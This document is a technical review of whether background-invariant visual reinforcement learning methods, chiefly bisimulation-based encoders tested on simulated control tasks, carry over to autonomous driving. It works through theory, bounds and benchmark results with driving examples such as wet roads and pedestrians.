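# Does background-invariant visual reinforcement learning carry over to autonomous driving? Evidence and safety assurance

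## Visual reinforcement learning, distractors and what a car's camera sees

Visual reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from camera images by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Most of the research takes place in simulation, where a robot can fall repeatedly without being damaged. Some researchers play unrelated video behind a simulated robot and look for training methods that keep its behaviour steady. Several of their papers name self-driving cars as an intended use, because a car's cameras capture a lot that has no bearing on driving. It is hard to tell whether the methods carry over to a car, partly because the images from its cameras are so different from those the simulated robot learns from.

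### A walker with a video behind it

A common test case is the walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. It belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks that *dm_control* (2020) describes. The agent is the program that controls the figure. At each time step it receives an observation, here a picture of the scene, and returns an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. After each action, the simulator moves the figure and gives a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when the torso is upright and well off the ground and the figure is moving forward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000.

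Eighteen numbers describe the state of a walker's body, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size used in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), contains 12,288. Agents that learn from pixels therefore begin with an encoder, a network that compresses the image into a short list of numbers called the representation. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, used an encoder with fifty outputs, and the policy receives only those. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts how the representation changes after each action.

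In the original suite, the camera follows the walker in front of a static backdrop under constant light. Stone and colleagues point out that every change in the picture therefore comes from something that matters to the task, so the encoder never has to learn what to ignore. They projected video clips onto the sky behind the figure without changing the physics. Such a video is a distractor, which is something in the image that varies but is irrelevant to the task as the reward defines it. When they trained policies on the plain backdrop and then faded in unseen footage, the best methods lost half their score before the footage made up a tenth of the blend. This was a zero-shot test, meaning that the test conditions never appeared in training and the policies did no further learning.

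### Why a network uses the background

Nothing in the training signal marks which pixels belong to the walker. Training strengthens the agent's response to whatever correlates with reward, which often includes the background. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward by moving horizontally through a level. Maps of what the agent responded to highlighted the timer in the corner and the clouds. Both track progress, because the timer runs during the level and the clouds move backwards as the character runs forward. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised scores on unseen levels by about a tenth.

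Song and colleagues write the observation as φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where s is the true state of the game. The features f(s) look the same in every version of the game, while the incidental features g_θ(s), such as textures and clouds, depend on the version θ. The function h combines the two into one image. If the agent trains on a single version, both parts contain information about the state. In the linear case they analyse, a policy can base a share α of its decision on f and 1 − α on g_θ, and every value of α gives the same training reward. Only a policy with α = 1 still works when the version changes. For a simple one-step problem, they prove that ordinary gradient descent does not remove the dependence on g_θ. In their experiments, the loss on new versions grew roughly with the square root of the number of incidental features.

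An agent's own behavior can also create misleading correlations. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding. Once an agent always takes the same path, it may be able to work out where it is from a timer, its own posture or its last few actions, without observing its surroundings. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn of a similar problem in driving, where a jointly trained model may rely on the car's own speed and route signals and underuse the cameras.

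A representation is background-invariant if it stays the same when only distractors change. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, aim for this by matching distances between representations to a bisimulation metric, which is zero when two situations give the same rewards now and later under the same actions. Song and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that the policy's output stay the same when θ changes. A policy can meet it by ignoring the parts of the encoder's output that still vary with θ. Both definitions depend on a choice of what doesn't matter, and in the walker experiments the researcher makes that choice by selecting the video. Unlike Sonic's clouds, that video is unrelated to the walker's progress, so the policy only has to learn to ignore noise, which is easier than ignoring a cue that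 was useful throughout training.

### The walker's camera and the car's camera

Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with driving. They argue that the images autonomous cars observe contain mostly irrelevant information, such as cloud shapes and building details, and that a change from day to night alters the picture without altering the dynamics or the reward. They tested the method on control tasks and then in CARLA, a driving simulator. *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also moves from control tasks to driving. *AD3* (2024) instead treats road scenes as noise, placing greyscale videos of cars driving behind the walker.

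The camera tracks the walker, keeping it in the middle of the frame. The task-relevant parts of the image are the figure and the ground under its feet, with the irrelevant parts behind them. An encoder could therefore filter out much of the irrelevant detail by learning to isolate one central shape. This would not work for a car whose cameras do not show the car itself. The CARLA experiment of Zhang and colleagues joins images from five outward-facing roof cameras into one strip of 84 by 420 pixels covering 300 degrees. When the car moves, nearly the whole strip moves with it, so motion does not separate the agent from the background either.

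What is relevant can also change within seconds, as when a door opens in a row of parked cars. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two scenes with much the same free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the car can reasonably use the space. The other has a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left. Lessons have just ended, and children may step out between the parked vehicles. The legal maximum speed may then be too fast, depending partly on whether it is a weekday or a holiday. An encoder might discard the school as an architectural detail. Defining relevance by future reward covers this case in principle, since the presence of a school helps predict children on the road and therefore possible collisions. But the agent has to meet such scenes often enough in training to learn this, and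 they are rare.

Zhang and colleagues treat a short stack of recent images as a complete description of the situation and leave partly hidden situations to future work. This matters little for a simulated walker whose whole body is in view, but a driving system may need to account for a child behind a van who appears in none of the images.

Engineers sometimes remove the background by hand instead. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) ran a camera-based steering network on a full-size car. They cropped 204 rows from the top and 35 from the bottom of each 503-row frame to focus the network on the road surface. This simple crop removes clouds, and it suited their test street, which had no intersections, but elsewhere it might cut off a traffic light.

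### Three kinds of visual change

Weather, light, scenery and moving imagery can each alter how a scene looks, hide part of it, or accompany a change in the road itself.

| Source of change | Alters appearance only | Hides information | Alters the road itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Grey sky, damp walls | Fog, drops on the lens | Ice, standing water |
| Light | Evening tint, shadows | Glare, darkness beyond the headlights | Little directly |
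| Scenery | Style of buildings, kind of trees | A hedge at a junction, a parked van | Roadworks, a narrowed lane |
| Moving imagery | Clouds, an advertising screen | Spray from a lorry | A pedestrian leaving the kerb |

Invariance is the right goal for changes in the appearance column, because they don't alter the best action. When a change hides information, the best action usually becomes more cautious. A driver slows down in fog because there may be something ahead, but a policy with the same representation in fog as in sunshine would not slow down. Ice or a pedestrian changes the consequences of an action, so the representation has to change too.

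Rain belongs in all three weather cells. Zhang and colleagues report that their driving agent learns invariance to "clouds, weather, and time of day". Invariance to clouds is plainly desirable, but invariance to weather is safe only if rain changes nothing except the picture. Tests with image corruptions, which are controlled degradations of the camera image such as blur, dimming, noise or synthetic fog, have a similar limit. The 41 camera corruptions that Lambertenghi and colleagues used include rain, snow, frost and sun glare, but the software applies them after the camera has taken the image, so the tyres keep their grip. Such tests can show a good deal about how a driving system handles changes in appearance and hidden information, but nothing about how it handles a slippery road.

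### How driving systems use camera images

According to Ullrich and colleagues, the predominant design is a modular stack, a chain of separate programs from sensors to actuators. The perception module takes in camera images along with radar and lidar (laser ranging) data and produces a model of the surroundings, such as a map of free and occupied space. The planner works from that model, and the control module turns the plan into steering and braking. If the model is correct, much of the background has been removed before the planner acts. Engineers generally train perception on labelled images, so the natural place for reinforcement learning is the planner, which in this design doesn't need camera images as input. Distractors are then mainly a problem for the object detectors, and the walker research provides little evidence about those.

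An end-to-end policy learns to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Guan and colleagues note that many such systems still contain internal maps or lists of objects, but count as end-to-end because these parts are trained to serve the final plan. Most learn by imitating recorded or simulated experts. Reinforcement learning has had a smaller role, and Guan and colleagues judge it most useful for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the policy's own errors. Some camera-to-action agents learn by trial and error in a simulator, though *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the transfer from simulation to reality among the main difficulties. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a fast-growing alternative, in which a policy first learns to drive by imitation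 and is then refined with rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and moving smoothly. Because the encoder is largely formed before any reward is used, there is probably less room for methods that rely on reward to decide what an encoder should discard.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is built around a large pretrained image-and-text model. Hu and colleagues write its output as a = H(F(x)). The input x typically combines images from six to eight surround cameras with a written instruction and the car's own speed and steering. F is the image-and-text model, and H is an action head that turns F's result into a path or controls. In some designs the large model only gives guidance, and a faster planner produces the motion. Reinforcement learning is again used for post-training. In the most common scheme, the model proposes several paths for the same scene,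 a scoring rule grades them, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. If all the paths score alike, as often happens in routine traffic, the model learns very little from the update. Hu and colleagues expect broad pretraining to help VLAs in unfamiliar conditions, which is plausible but needs testing on degraded images.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores a system's outputs on recorded data, usually by measuring the distance between the model's proposed path and the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect what it sees next. If it drifts half a metre to the left, the next image comes from half a metre to the left. According to Guan and colleagues, the results of the two kinds of test differ partly because an open-loop test only covers situations that the human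 driver got into, and it penalises safe paths that differ from the recorded one.

Papers disagree about whether NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real scenes, is closed-loop. Hu and colleagues describe it that way, but Yang and colleagues class its first version as open-loop, which seems right, since the policy plans once and receives no observations of the result. The second version adds synthetic follow-up images that depend on the first plan. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA with traffic that reacts, is closed-loop throughout. In the scores that Yang and colleagues collected, a planner called EvaDrive beats a VLA called AutoVLA on the first version of NAVSIM by 94.9 to 89.1, but succeeds in only 40% of Bench2Drive runs, compared with AutoVLA's 58%. The comparison is rough, because training may have differed between the benchmarks.

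A more systematic study, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), found in simulation that open-loop errors track closed-loop driving even less well than earlier studies had reported. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the mismatch to compounding errors, recorded traffic that cannot react, and situations unlike those in the data. An open-loop test can also make a model look robust to fog when the model relies on its own speed reading and hardly uses the camera.

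### Three steps from the walker to the road

Whether background invariance carries over to driving comes down to three transfers, and each can fail separately.

Unlike a control task, a driving simulator has no central figure set against a separable background. It also has other road users, and the camera cannot see the whole scene. A method that works on control tasks may therefore fail in the simulator, even though the images are still synthetic and the simulated weather does not affect tyre grip.

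Recorded road images, unlike simulated ones, include the effects of real lenses, rain and streets. An encoder that ignores rendered shadows may still react to real ones. Guan and colleagues note that closed-loop simulation cannot by itself establish that results hold in the real world. Testing on recordings is more realistic, but it means going back to open-loop scoring.

Driving a real vehicle adds feedback, hardware delays and physical consequences that recorded images lack. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the same corruptions to recorded data and to the live camera of a moving car, and found that robustness on the recordings did not consistently transfer. Some corruptions with a mild effect on recorded data led to lane departures or collisions on the road, while others that badly disrupted the model's outputs had little visible effect on the drive. So neither good nor poor scores on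 recordings reliably predict how the car will drive. Tests on real vehicles remain scarce, as Yang and colleagues observe, because they need cars, safety drivers and permits, and the published ones differ too much in vehicles, sensors and scenarios to compare easily.

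## What theory says an invariant representation keeps and discards

An encoder that ignores the background needs a rule for what counts as background. Much of the theory in visual reinforcement learning uses bisimulation, which compares two situations by what can happen next rather than how they look. Under this rule, the encoder discards clouds because they don't affect the reward. Whether it keeps a wet road or a pedestrian at the kerb is less obvious, and depends on the version of bisimulation, the reward and the training data.

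### Bisimulation and the distance built on it

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both, and the same probabilities of moving on to each group of bisimilar states. A street with a red parked car and the same street with a blue one are bisimilar for a driver, because no sequence of actions makes their rewards differ. The relation is all or nothing, and the tiniest difference in reward breaks it, as Zhang and colleagues note. They therefore start from a distance, the bisimulation metric, which grows gradually as the consequences diverge:

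d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [(1 − c)·|R(s,a) − R(s′,a)| + c·W1(P(s,a), P(s′,a))]

R(s,a) is the immediate reward, P(s,a) is the probability distribution over next states, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. The distance takes the maximum over actions, so it depends on the action that separates the two states most, even if a sensible driver would rarely take it.

W1 is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. Each distribution is like sand piled on the possible next states, and W1 is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves, measured by d. If each state has only one possible successor, W1 is the distance d between the two successors. If the distributions differ only in where they put one per cent of the probability, W1 is one per cent of the distance between those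 two states. With rewards between 0 and 1, d never exceeds 1.

### How Deep Bisimulation for Control works

Nobody can compute this metric exactly for camera images, largely because of the maximum over actions. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, trains an encoder φ so that distances between representations approximate it. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent encodes the current images as z = φ(s), acts, and stores the images, action, reward and next images in a memory.
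2. The program draws 128 stored transitions at random and pairs them with a shuffled copy of themselves, giving pairs of unrelated moments.
3. It updates the policy and the estimate of future reward, and lets errors in that estimate adjust the encoder too.
4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss given below.
5. It updates its world model, or dynamics model.

For a pair of moments i and j, the encoder loss is

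J(φ) = (‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ·W2(P̂(z_i,a_i), P̂(z_j,a_j)))²

The first term adds up the absolute differences between the two representations. The other terms form its target, which is the difference in reward plus a discounted distance between the predicted next representations. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, here 0.99. Training holds the representations inside the W2 term fixed while it updates the encoder, so that the target does not shift as the encoder changes. W2 is similar to W1 but squares distances before averaging them. When the dynamics model outputs bell curves, W2 has a simple formula that depends only on how far apart their centres are and how much their spreads differ. The loss does not compare pixels, so training moves the representations of two images with different clouds towards the same point if their rewards and predicted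 futures agree.

DBC drops the maximum over actions and compares rewards and predictions only for the actions the agent took, so it approximates the on-policy bisimulation metric, which considers only the current policy's behaviour. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, list three further departures from the theory. DBC uses W2 in place of W1, measures distance one way between representations and another way inside W2, and relies on a learned dynamics model instead of the true dynamics. The proofs that a unique metric exists do not cover this combination. DBC's own convergence theorem also assumes that the policy keeps improving, but the policy receives only the encoder's output, so a bad encoder can stop that improvement.

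### How loose the value bound is

Suppose an encoder merges states that lie within ε of one another. Let V*(s) be the largest discounted total of reward that any policy can expect from s. Zhang and colleagues prove that merging changes this value by a limited amount:

|V*(s) − V*(φ(s))| ≤ 2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c))

The error from merging goes to zero as ε does. If the encoder's distances are wrong by up to L, ε + L replaces ε.

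With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. The underlying theorem requires c to be at least γ, and setting c = 0.99 makes the bound's denominator 0.0001. A guarantee within one unit of return then requires ε to be at most 0.00005, where the maximum distance is 1. At ε = 0.005 the bound is 100, the largest possible return, so it is uninformative. DBC's loss omits the factor 1 − c, so its distances can reach 100, but the largest allowed ε grows by the same factor. The learning error L counts toward the same limit as ε. Because L is the worst error over all pairs of states, a low average training loss does not show that L is small enough.

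Errors in the dynamics model make the problem worse, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong derive a bound that includes them. At the same settings, with distances of up to 100, the bound multiplies the largest transition error by 19,800. Keeping the bound within one unit of return would require that error to be no more than about half a millionth of the distance range.

These representations can still work. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong got surprisingly strong results with c below γ, where their bound gains a penalty term. For γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9 that penalty is 180 units, more than any agent can earn, so the bound guarantees nothing. Evidence for such an encoder has to come from experiments, because the theorem gives no useful guarantee at any accuracy a neural network is likely to reach.

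### Wet roads and the causal ancestors of the reward

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a representation built on the metric contains information about all causal ancestors of the reward, meaning every variable that influences it directly or through other variables. Changing any other variable leaves all present and future rewards the same whatever the agent does, so the distance between two states that differ only in that variable is zero. An encoder trained for walking should therefore work for running, but not for picking things up, because objects don't influence a walking reward. For driving, Zhang and colleagues place the change from day to night outside the set of causal ancestors.

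An invariant representation should keep information about rain, because rain changes the dynamics. Water reduces tyre grip, which lengthens the stopping distance. Full braking from 90 km/h takes about 45 metres on a dry road and 80 metres on a wet one, assuming typical friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4. If a lorry is stopped 60 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only on the dry road.

This example uses c = 0.9 and treats braking as one step. It assumes that the two scenes differ only in the water, that hard braking is the action that separates them most, and that only the wet car then loses one unit of reward. The two successor states are (1 − 0.9) × 1 = 0.1 apart. The current states give the same immediate reward, so their distance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Because the exact metric gives the wet and dry states a nonzero distance, an encoder that follows it is not invariant to rain.

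DBC's on-policy version can give the wet and dry scenes the same representation. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² from the same speed takes about 156 metres on either surface, because even the wet road has more than enough grip. A policy that always brakes early and gently gets the same rewards and reaches the same positions in both scenes, so the on-policy distance between them is zero and the loss pulls their representations together. When the policy first has to make an emergency stop, its input may no longer show that the road is wet. The proof about causal ancestors does not cover this case, because it uses the maximum over actions.

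Exploration reduces this problem in a simulator. DBC's policy learner receives a bonus for varied actions, so it sometimes brakes hard, and its memory then contains evidence that wet roads differ from dry ones. Recordings of careful human drivers contain little such evidence. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that when an agent learns only from a fixed dataset, missing transitions can let training reach zero error with the wrong distances. In its example, the data hold one transition from each of two states, both with zero reward, and no transitions from the states that follow. Training can assign any distance C to the first two states and C/γ to the two that follow. These values satisfy the equation that defines the metric, so the training error is zero, although the true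 distance between the first two states is zero. Training can also reach zero error by setting both distances to zero when the true distance is positive. This second case is the dangerous one for driving, because the representation could then treat a wet road as if it were dry.

The proposed remedy is expectile regression, which penalises errors in one direction more than the other and so avoids relying on estimates for states outside the data. Together with rescaled rewards, it improved two existing algorithms on standard offline benchmarks, but it cannot supply emergency stops that are missing from the recorded data.

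### Other errors of the on-policy distance

The on-policy distance can also merge states that call for different actions. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, adapted here to driving. In one scene the car should pass an obstacle on the left, and in another on the right. Suppose a half-trained policy drives straight on half the time, for a reward of 0, and passes on the correct side the other half, for a reward of 1. The average reward is one half in both scenes. If the futures also match, the on-policy distance between the scenes is zero, even though they require opposite manoeuvres.

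One proposed revision averages the reward differences over all pairs of actions instead of subtracting one scene's average reward from the other's. The reward part of the distance between the two scenes is then one half. But the same formula also gives one half between either scene and itself, because two independent draws from the policy disagree half the time. The revised distance therefore no longer treats the two scenes as identical, but it also separates pictures that differ only in their background whenever the policy acts at random. The published comparison used control tasks with plain backgrounds, where this separation would not show.

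*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite error, keeping what the encoder should drop. They prove that the exact metric removes distractors completely if the distractors evolve independently of the task, but that the on-policy version can fail to do so even when the policy is optimal. This can happen when two routes are equally good and the policy picks between them by the colour of the sky. Sky colour then predicts what happens next, so the on-policy distance depends on it.

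All five metric-learning methods that Luo and colleagues compared are based on the on-policy metric or a closely related one. An encoder they trained on the metric loss alone filtered out some noise, but less than one trained to predict its own next representation. Much of the robustness that papers credit to bisimulation may therefore come from the prediction losses that usually accompany it.

Chen and Pan (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Representations for Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Meta-learner of Behavioral Similarities*, attribute part of the approximation error to DBC's fixed formula for the distance between representations. They found that the formula fits the target poorly and argue that it may discard information the policy needs. They replace it with small networks that learn the comparison, and they learn the weight c during training. This improves the fit, but the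 target is still the on-policy metric. When that metric assigns zero distance between wet and dry roads, a better fit does not help the representation distinguish them.

### A person at the kerb

Now suppose that one kerb is empty and another has a person standing at it, who steps out once in a thousand times. When that happens, the car loses one unit of reward at the next step. Nothing else differs between the kerbs. With c = 0.9, the collision and no-collision states are 0.1 apart, as before, but only a thousandth of the probability has to move, so W1 is 0.0001 and the distance between the two kerbs is 0.00009. That is a thousand times smaller than the distance between the wet and dry roads, and learning error can easily exceed it.

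This happens even with the exact metric and the maximum over actions. It is also correct under the metric, because the expected loss is only about a thousandth of a unit. A bound on value error allows the encoder to drop the pedestrian for the same reason.

In DBC the shrinkage may be milder. W2 averages squared distances and then takes the square root, so the effect of a rare event scales with the square root of its probability, which is about a thirtieth here instead of a thousandth. DBC benefits only if its dynamics model has learned that outcomes vary more when a person is at the kerb, and it has few examples to learn from. If one stored moment in a hundred shows someone at a kerb, then one in 100,000 shows someone stepping out. DBC's memory of a million transitions would hold about ten of these, and roughly one batch in 780 would include one.

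The obvious correction is a larger penalty for hitting people. Raising it from one unit to 1,000 brings the distance back to 0.09, but also widens the range of possible distances about a thousandfold, so it helps only if the learning error does not grow in proportion. Training on more frequent examples, for instance from a simulator in which pedestrians often step out, avoids this problem but requires the designers to think of the hazard beforehand.

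DBC's driving experiment illustrates how much the choice of reward matters. Zhang and colleagues reward metres of progress along a motorway, minus 0.0001 for each newton-second of collision impulse and a penalty for steering. Knocking a 75-kilogram pedestrian to a speed of 10 metres per second takes an impulse of 750 newton-seconds, which reduces the reward by 0.075, the equivalent of 7.5 centimetres of progress. Their motorway has no pedestrians, and they wrote the reward only to compare representations, so this is not a flaw in the experiment. But if pedestrians were added, training on that reward would do little to make an encoder represent them.

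In this theory, the reward and the training data therefore determine what counts as relevant. An encoder can match its target perfectly and still discard something every driver watches for, if the reward gives it too little weight or its consequences rarely appear in the data.

### Fog, darkness and memory

Fog and darkness raise a different problem because they hide part of the state. Zhang and colleagues assume block structure, meaning that each observation could have come from only one state. In thick fog, however, an empty road and a road with a stopped car can produce the same grey image. No encoder can tell the two apart from that image, and the metric compares fully known states, so it does not determine what a careful driver should do. The assumption also fails in the day-to-night example wherever the headlights do not reach.

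One response is to compare histories. Images recorded before the fog thickened can show the stopped car when the current image does not. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, define bisimulation on whole sequences of observations and actions, and train for it with an objective called VIBES. Their definition again covers every action, not just the policy's own. The guarantee requires training data that cover all histories and actions, which for driving would include wet emergency stops and pedestrians stepping into the road. It also requires an encoder that can retain all relevant information exactly, and they prove that their own noisy encoder cannot. They add that the theory does not ensure that distractors are removed, since an encoder that kept the entire history would also satisfy it. The encoder discards information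 because the representation has limited capacity, and this can remove a rare hazard as well as irrelevant details such as leaves on trees.

### Collapse when rewards barely vary

The on-policy distance between any two states is at most a constant times the largest difference in reward that the current policy experiences. If all rewards are equal, every distance is zero and the ideal encoder maps every image to the same point. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding collapse. The risk is greatest when rewards are sparse, meaning almost always zero, as when an agent early in training rarely reaches its goal. A reward that only penalises collisions would be sparse for a competent driver, and rewards vary little during steady motorway driving. When the dynamics are deterministic, the average distance between states is exactly proportional to the average difference in reward, so the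 representation shrinks as driving becomes uneventful.

The opposite failure, in which the distances between representations grow without limit, also occurs. This can happen if the dynamics model predicts representations slightly farther apart than those the encoder produces, because the next round of training moves the encoder's representations farther apart to match. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this in a pole-balancing task after narrowing the rewarded range of angles to one per cent of its usual width. DBC diverged, while the reinforcement-learning algorithm it builds on solved the task on its own. Once they added irrelevant noise to the input, that algorithm failed as well.

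They propose three remedies. A cap on the size of the representation, set from the range of rewards, stops the growth. An extra reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicts badly gives the metric a signal when the task's own reward provides none. An additional loss makes the encoder keep enough information to infer which action led from one state to the next. With these changes, the agent solved the noisy pole-balancing task and did far better than DBC on two simulated robots with video backgrounds.

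Each remedy needs care when applied to driving. Seeking out states that the model predicts badly would be reckless on a street, though it is acceptable in a simulator. Training the representation to infer the car's actions preserves information about what those actions influence, such as the car's motion past the kerb. But a pedestrian's decision to cross is largely outside the car's control, so the loss does little to preserve information about the pedestrian. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information can lead to "unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios".

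*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer remedy, which replaces the observed rewards in the reward term with random samples from a learned predictor. Because the samples are noisy, two of them almost never match, and the average distance stays above zero even where every true reward is zero. This prevents complete collapse, but the noise separates two views of the same scene as readily as it separates a safe scene from a dangerous one. The useful information comes from the predictor, which is trained on rewards summed over several future steps, so that a later reward can separate states before it arrives. A predictor trained on data with almost no collisions will not predict one. Liang, Liu and colleagues tested the method on robot manipulation and mazes.

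### What bounds the generalization gap

The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's performance in training and in new conditions. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, bound it for an agent that trains on clean images and then meets a distractor, which they write as a function f that turns each image s into f(s). For a fixed policy the bound has three parts:

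gap ≤ A·ζ + B·ε₀ + K·ϱ

Here ζ is the change in dynamics between training and test, ε₀ is the change in starting conditions, and ϱ is the largest distance between the representations of s and f(s). Estimating performance from a limited number of training episodes adds terms that shrink as the number of episodes grows.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that keeping ϱ small matters most because it is the only one of the three that a designer controls, but it is not necessarily the largest. K grows with episode length only up to a ceiling proportional to 1/(1 − γ), while A can grow exponentially. If a small difference in the car's state grows by 5% per step over 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ζ exceeds 10¹⁹, apart from a constant for how sharply the reward responds to the state. The bound is then too loose to be informative. The result is helpful when only the backdrop changes,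 because ζ is then zero. On a wet road ζ is positive, and a representation with ϱ = 0 makes the policy act exactly as it would on a dry road, so the bound gives no assurance against the loss of grip.

The proof also assumes smooth dynamics, in which small differences in state or action have proportionately small effects. A skid or a collision can violate this assumption. Lyu and colleagues accept that their theory would not hold for abrupt changes of unlimited size, which they regard as emergencies outside its scope.

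Lyu and colleagues compared six algorithms on simulated control tasks, replaying the same movements with altered colours or video backgrounds. The algorithms known to generalize well generally had the smallest changes in representation, and a simple image-augmentation method had the largest. That fits the theory, but a small ϱ doesn't guarantee a good encoder. An encoder that maps every image to the same point has ϱ = 0, and distractors cause no performance gap because the agent performs equally badly with and without them. Lyu and colleagues therefore also ask for good training performance. But an agent can perform well in training even if its encoder lacks information that the training conditions never required, such as whether the road is wet or dry.

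### Excessive invariance

Research on image classifiers shows that networks do ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They combined the values that decide the class of one image with the remaining values from an image of another class, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They attributed this to the usual training loss, which requires a network to use only enough evidence to separate the training classes and lets it ignore the rest.

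Training a classifier to ignore small changes to an image can make it miss changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small alterations to images that changed what people saw in them. Classifiers trained to resist small alterations kept their original answers, which were now wrong. This training treats every change below a certain size as irrelevant, but the size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to its importance, since a distant pedestrian may cover fewer pixels than a passing cloud.

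Jacobsen and colleagues reduced the problem of networks ignoring too much by adding a loss that removes class information from the values the classifier does not use. This requires labels for everything that matters, and a reward carries much less information than an object's name. A driving encoder can be checked for the same problem with pairs of images that look almost alike but call for different actions, such as the same bend with and without ice, or the same kerb with and without a child. Tests that only swap backgrounds cannot find this fault, since an encoder that ignores too much passes them easily. A monitor that reads only the encoder's output cannot find it either, because the encoder has already discarded the information the monitor would need.

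## Experiments in simulated control tasks with changing backgrounds

Because the theoretical bounds are loose, the case for background invariance rests on experiments. Most of them take tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and change the backgrounds but not the physics. The best methods now keep most of their score when unfamiliar video plays behind the robot. Results depend heavily on whether the backgrounds varied during training, and several methods miss things that matter to the task but aren't affected by the robot's actions.

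### The test beds

The simplest test plays natural video behind the robot throughout training, so the agent can learn from its rewards that the video doesn't matter. The footage usually comes from Kinetics, a large collection of short clips of human actions. DBC's experiments used greyscale clips, while *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) used colour, which gives the encoder more irrelevant detail to handle.

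In the Distracting Control Suite of Stone and colleagues, the colour of the robot's body also drifts during an episode, and the camera's viewpoint shifts. A difficulty setting controls the number of videos and how fast and far the colours and camera change. Freed and colleagues trained agents with all three distractions at the easy setting, using four video clips, and tested them with four others. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024) trained on plain scenes and used the suite only for testing.

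In the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, agents always train on plain scenes. The "color hard" test changes the scene's colours. The "video easy" test plays one of ten videos behind the robot and leaves the floor visible. The "video hard" test draws on 100 videos and also removes the floor, so the robot seems to float in the footage.

All these tests measure the return, the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, which has a maximum of 1,000. Grooten and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps, ran 20 test episodes after every 10,000 steps, and averaged the results from the last tenth of training. They did this in five separate training runs, each with a different random seed.

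Returns from agents trained with video backgrounds and tested on new clips are not comparable with returns from agents trained on plain backgrounds and tested with video, even when the robot and the task are the same. The first design tests agents on new examples of a kind of variation they were trained on, like developing a car on recordings from many rainy days and then testing it on another rainy day. The second is a zero-shot test, like developing the car only in dry weather and then testing it in rain.

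### Augmentation

Many of the earlier methods extend soft actor-critic (SAC), a 2018 algorithm that puts two networks on top of the encoder: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic. The critic outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards a target y, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next moment.

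SVEA, a method from 2021, also trains the critic on altered copies of the images. Its usual alteration for video backgrounds, called overlay, blends the camera image o with a random photograph x:

δ(o) = α·o + (1 − α)·x

The photographs come from Places365, a collection of pictures of places, and α is normally 0.5. With f as the encoder, the critic's loss is

L = (Q(f(s), a) − y)² + (Q(f(δ(s)), a) − y)²

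SVEA computes the target y from unaltered images and trains the actor only on those images, which keeps learning stable. Averaging a sky pixel of brightness 200 with a dark photograph pixel of 40 gives 120, while averaging it with a bright one of 220 gives 210. The target stays the same, so the critic can reduce its error by responding less to the sky. Grooten and colleagues measured mean returns of 175 for SAC and 481 for SVEA on six video-hard tasks, and 563 and 845 on video easy.

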